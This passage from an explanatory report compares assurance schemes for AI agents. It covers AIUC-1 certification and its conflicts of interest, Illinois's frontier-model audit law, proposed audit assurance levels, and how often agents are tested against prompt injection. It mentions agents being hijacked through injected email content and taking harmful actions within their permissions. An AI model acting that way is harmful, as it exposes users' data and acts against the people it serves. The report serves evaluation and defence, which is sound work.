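The most serious criticism of AIUC-1 concerns AIUC's many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. According to Schellman, AIUC's own team also carries out the initial assessment of what the customer lacks and then helps close the gaps. Having helped a customer prepare, AIUC has some reason to want it to pass.

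Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Ordinary SOC 2 auditors don't have this incentive. But it applies only to losses that AIUC insures, so it is weaker when a vendor gets the certificate without buying insurance, or when the people harmed never make a claim.

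AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the FSB and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could spread false confidence. AIUC is independent of the vendor but has a commercial interest in the certificate it issues, so the test results would be easier to trust if a separate company ran the attacks.

Vendors also have a lot of control over the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can decide which agent to certify, with which tools and data. AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest ones, which is sensible, but a certificate for one agent provides no evidence about the others. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate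 reflects only the annual audit.

### Auditing the developers of frontier models

A vendor's certificate covers its agent, but the model inside the agent usually comes from another company. A few laws now regulate the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of those developers. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

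Illinois's AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor will check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The Act also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California's and New York's frontier model laws require no such audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

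Much of the audit will depend on a framework the developer writes. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires large developers to create, publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, governance and outside evaluations. As in a SOC 2 examination, the auditor will therefore judge the company partly against its own commitments. But the framework is public, so critics can see when those commitments are weak. Skadden adds that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

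The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A critical audit report might do more damage than the penalty if customers or investors read it.

The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. This requirement could fill a gap in SOC 2 reports on commercial products, which very probably left out the research environment behind the Hugging Face attack. How developers and the Illinois Attorney General interpret the Act will determine whether a benchmark run on an unreleased model counts as internal use and whether an auditor would examine it. The harm from an email agent disclosing one account number is far below the level the Act addresses.

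How much an auditor can conclude also depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with more confidence in the conclusions at the higher ones. The lower two already differ a great deal:

| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | At least months |
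| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's practices |
| Access to the model | Several versions and settings, through the API | Partial access to its internals, with safeguards removed if necessary |
| Records | A limited amount of non-public information | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, and samples of training and testing logs |
| People | – | Interviews across several departments |

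An auditor at AAL-2 would also see some of the training data and records of how the company allocated its computing power. The computing records could help reveal a large training run that the company hadn't mentioned.

METR's investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit either AAL-1 or AAL-2. It was shorter than an AAL-1 audit, but the investigators read full transcripts and interviewed staff. Judging OpenAI's safety practices in general would need something closer to AAL-2, including samples that the company had not chosen.

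### Four risks compared

The table compares the assessments on four problems that an email agent, or the model inside it, might have. It lists the evidence an assessor would normally examine, so a company may do more than the table shows.

| Assessment | Injection | Harmful action within permissions | Unannounced model change | Missing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | A control against it, if management lists one | Who approved the permissions | A sample of recorded changes | Whether logging is on; fields not fixed |
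| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's risk assessment | The company's risk assessment | How the company manages changes | Event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Records of attacks by specialists, where applicable | Access controls | Whether audits respond to significant changes | The company's logging controls |
| HITRUST | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Least privilege for models | Review of the model card | Logs of inputs and outputs |
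| AIUC-1 | Outside attacks every quarter | Outside tests of tool calls every quarter | Approval and internal tests, then the next quarterly test | Inputs, steps and outputs; approvals optional |
| Illinois audit | Only if it bears on catastrophic risk | Only if it bears on catastrophic risk | A public report when a substantially modified model is deployed | Records of the developer's compliance |
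| AAL-2 (proposed) | Direct tests, with or without safeguards | Past incidents and safety documents | Samples of training logs | Samples of testing logs |

AIUC-1 provides the most direct evidence on injection and on harmful actions within an agent's permissions, because its testers try to cause both. Unannounced model changes are harder for every scheme to address, because the vendor may not know there is anything to approve or test. The Illinois report would help only if the developer considered the modification substantial.

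HITRUST and AIUC-1 both call for logging inputs and outputs, which is more than an auditor can count on under SOC 2. None of the schemes in the table guarantees a record of who approved a particular email. A deployer that wants one should require it in the vendor contract.

### Whether to test the product

The best argument for testing the product is that it measures how often the agent fails, which a clean SOC 2 report may not show. A buyer could also compare two vendors if both faced the same attacks, whereas comparing them by their SOC 2 controls is almost impossible because each vendor chooses its own.

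A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.6, so customers benefited from that change, but an update could also make an agent easier to hijack, and the old certificate would not reflect it.

Quarterly tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose a vendor replaces its model twice a year, at random times in different quarters. Each new model would be in use for about six and a half weeks on average before its first outside test, so customers would spend roughly three months of the year using a version that no outside tester had attacked. With annual tests, the average delay after a single change would be six months.

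The vendor can retest sooner if it knows about the change. AIUC's advice to the FSB lists changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model version, a different system prompt, another tool or wider permissions. AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. AIUC-1 also calls for approval and internal testing of important changes before deployment. For changes it doesn't name, it gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of what should need approval. That threshold is too loose for prompt injection. If the success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 9%, attackers would succeed more than four times as often, but the agent's resistance would fall by less than 10%, from 98% to 91%.

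To catch silent changes, the vendor could run a small fixed set of attacks every night. With 500 attacks, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 9% would mean about 45 successes instead of 10, which someone should notice the next morning. New kinds of attack could still get through, so the nightly run can't replace outside testers who adapt their methods.

Some results last longer because they don't depend on the model. If the harness holds every email to an unlisted recipient, a test of that rule remains valid after the model changes, provided nobody changes the harness or its permissions. An audit of how the vendor approves changes also remains relevant because it covers the process the next model will go through. These are good reasons to keep SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 alongside product tests.

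The objection therefore supports frequent testing more than it supports not testing. SOC 2 reports also describe the past, and a three-month-old test of a known version is still more informative about injection than a current report with no test. A buyer should ask for the date of the latest test, the exact model version, the number of attacks that succeeded, and what the vendor has changed since.
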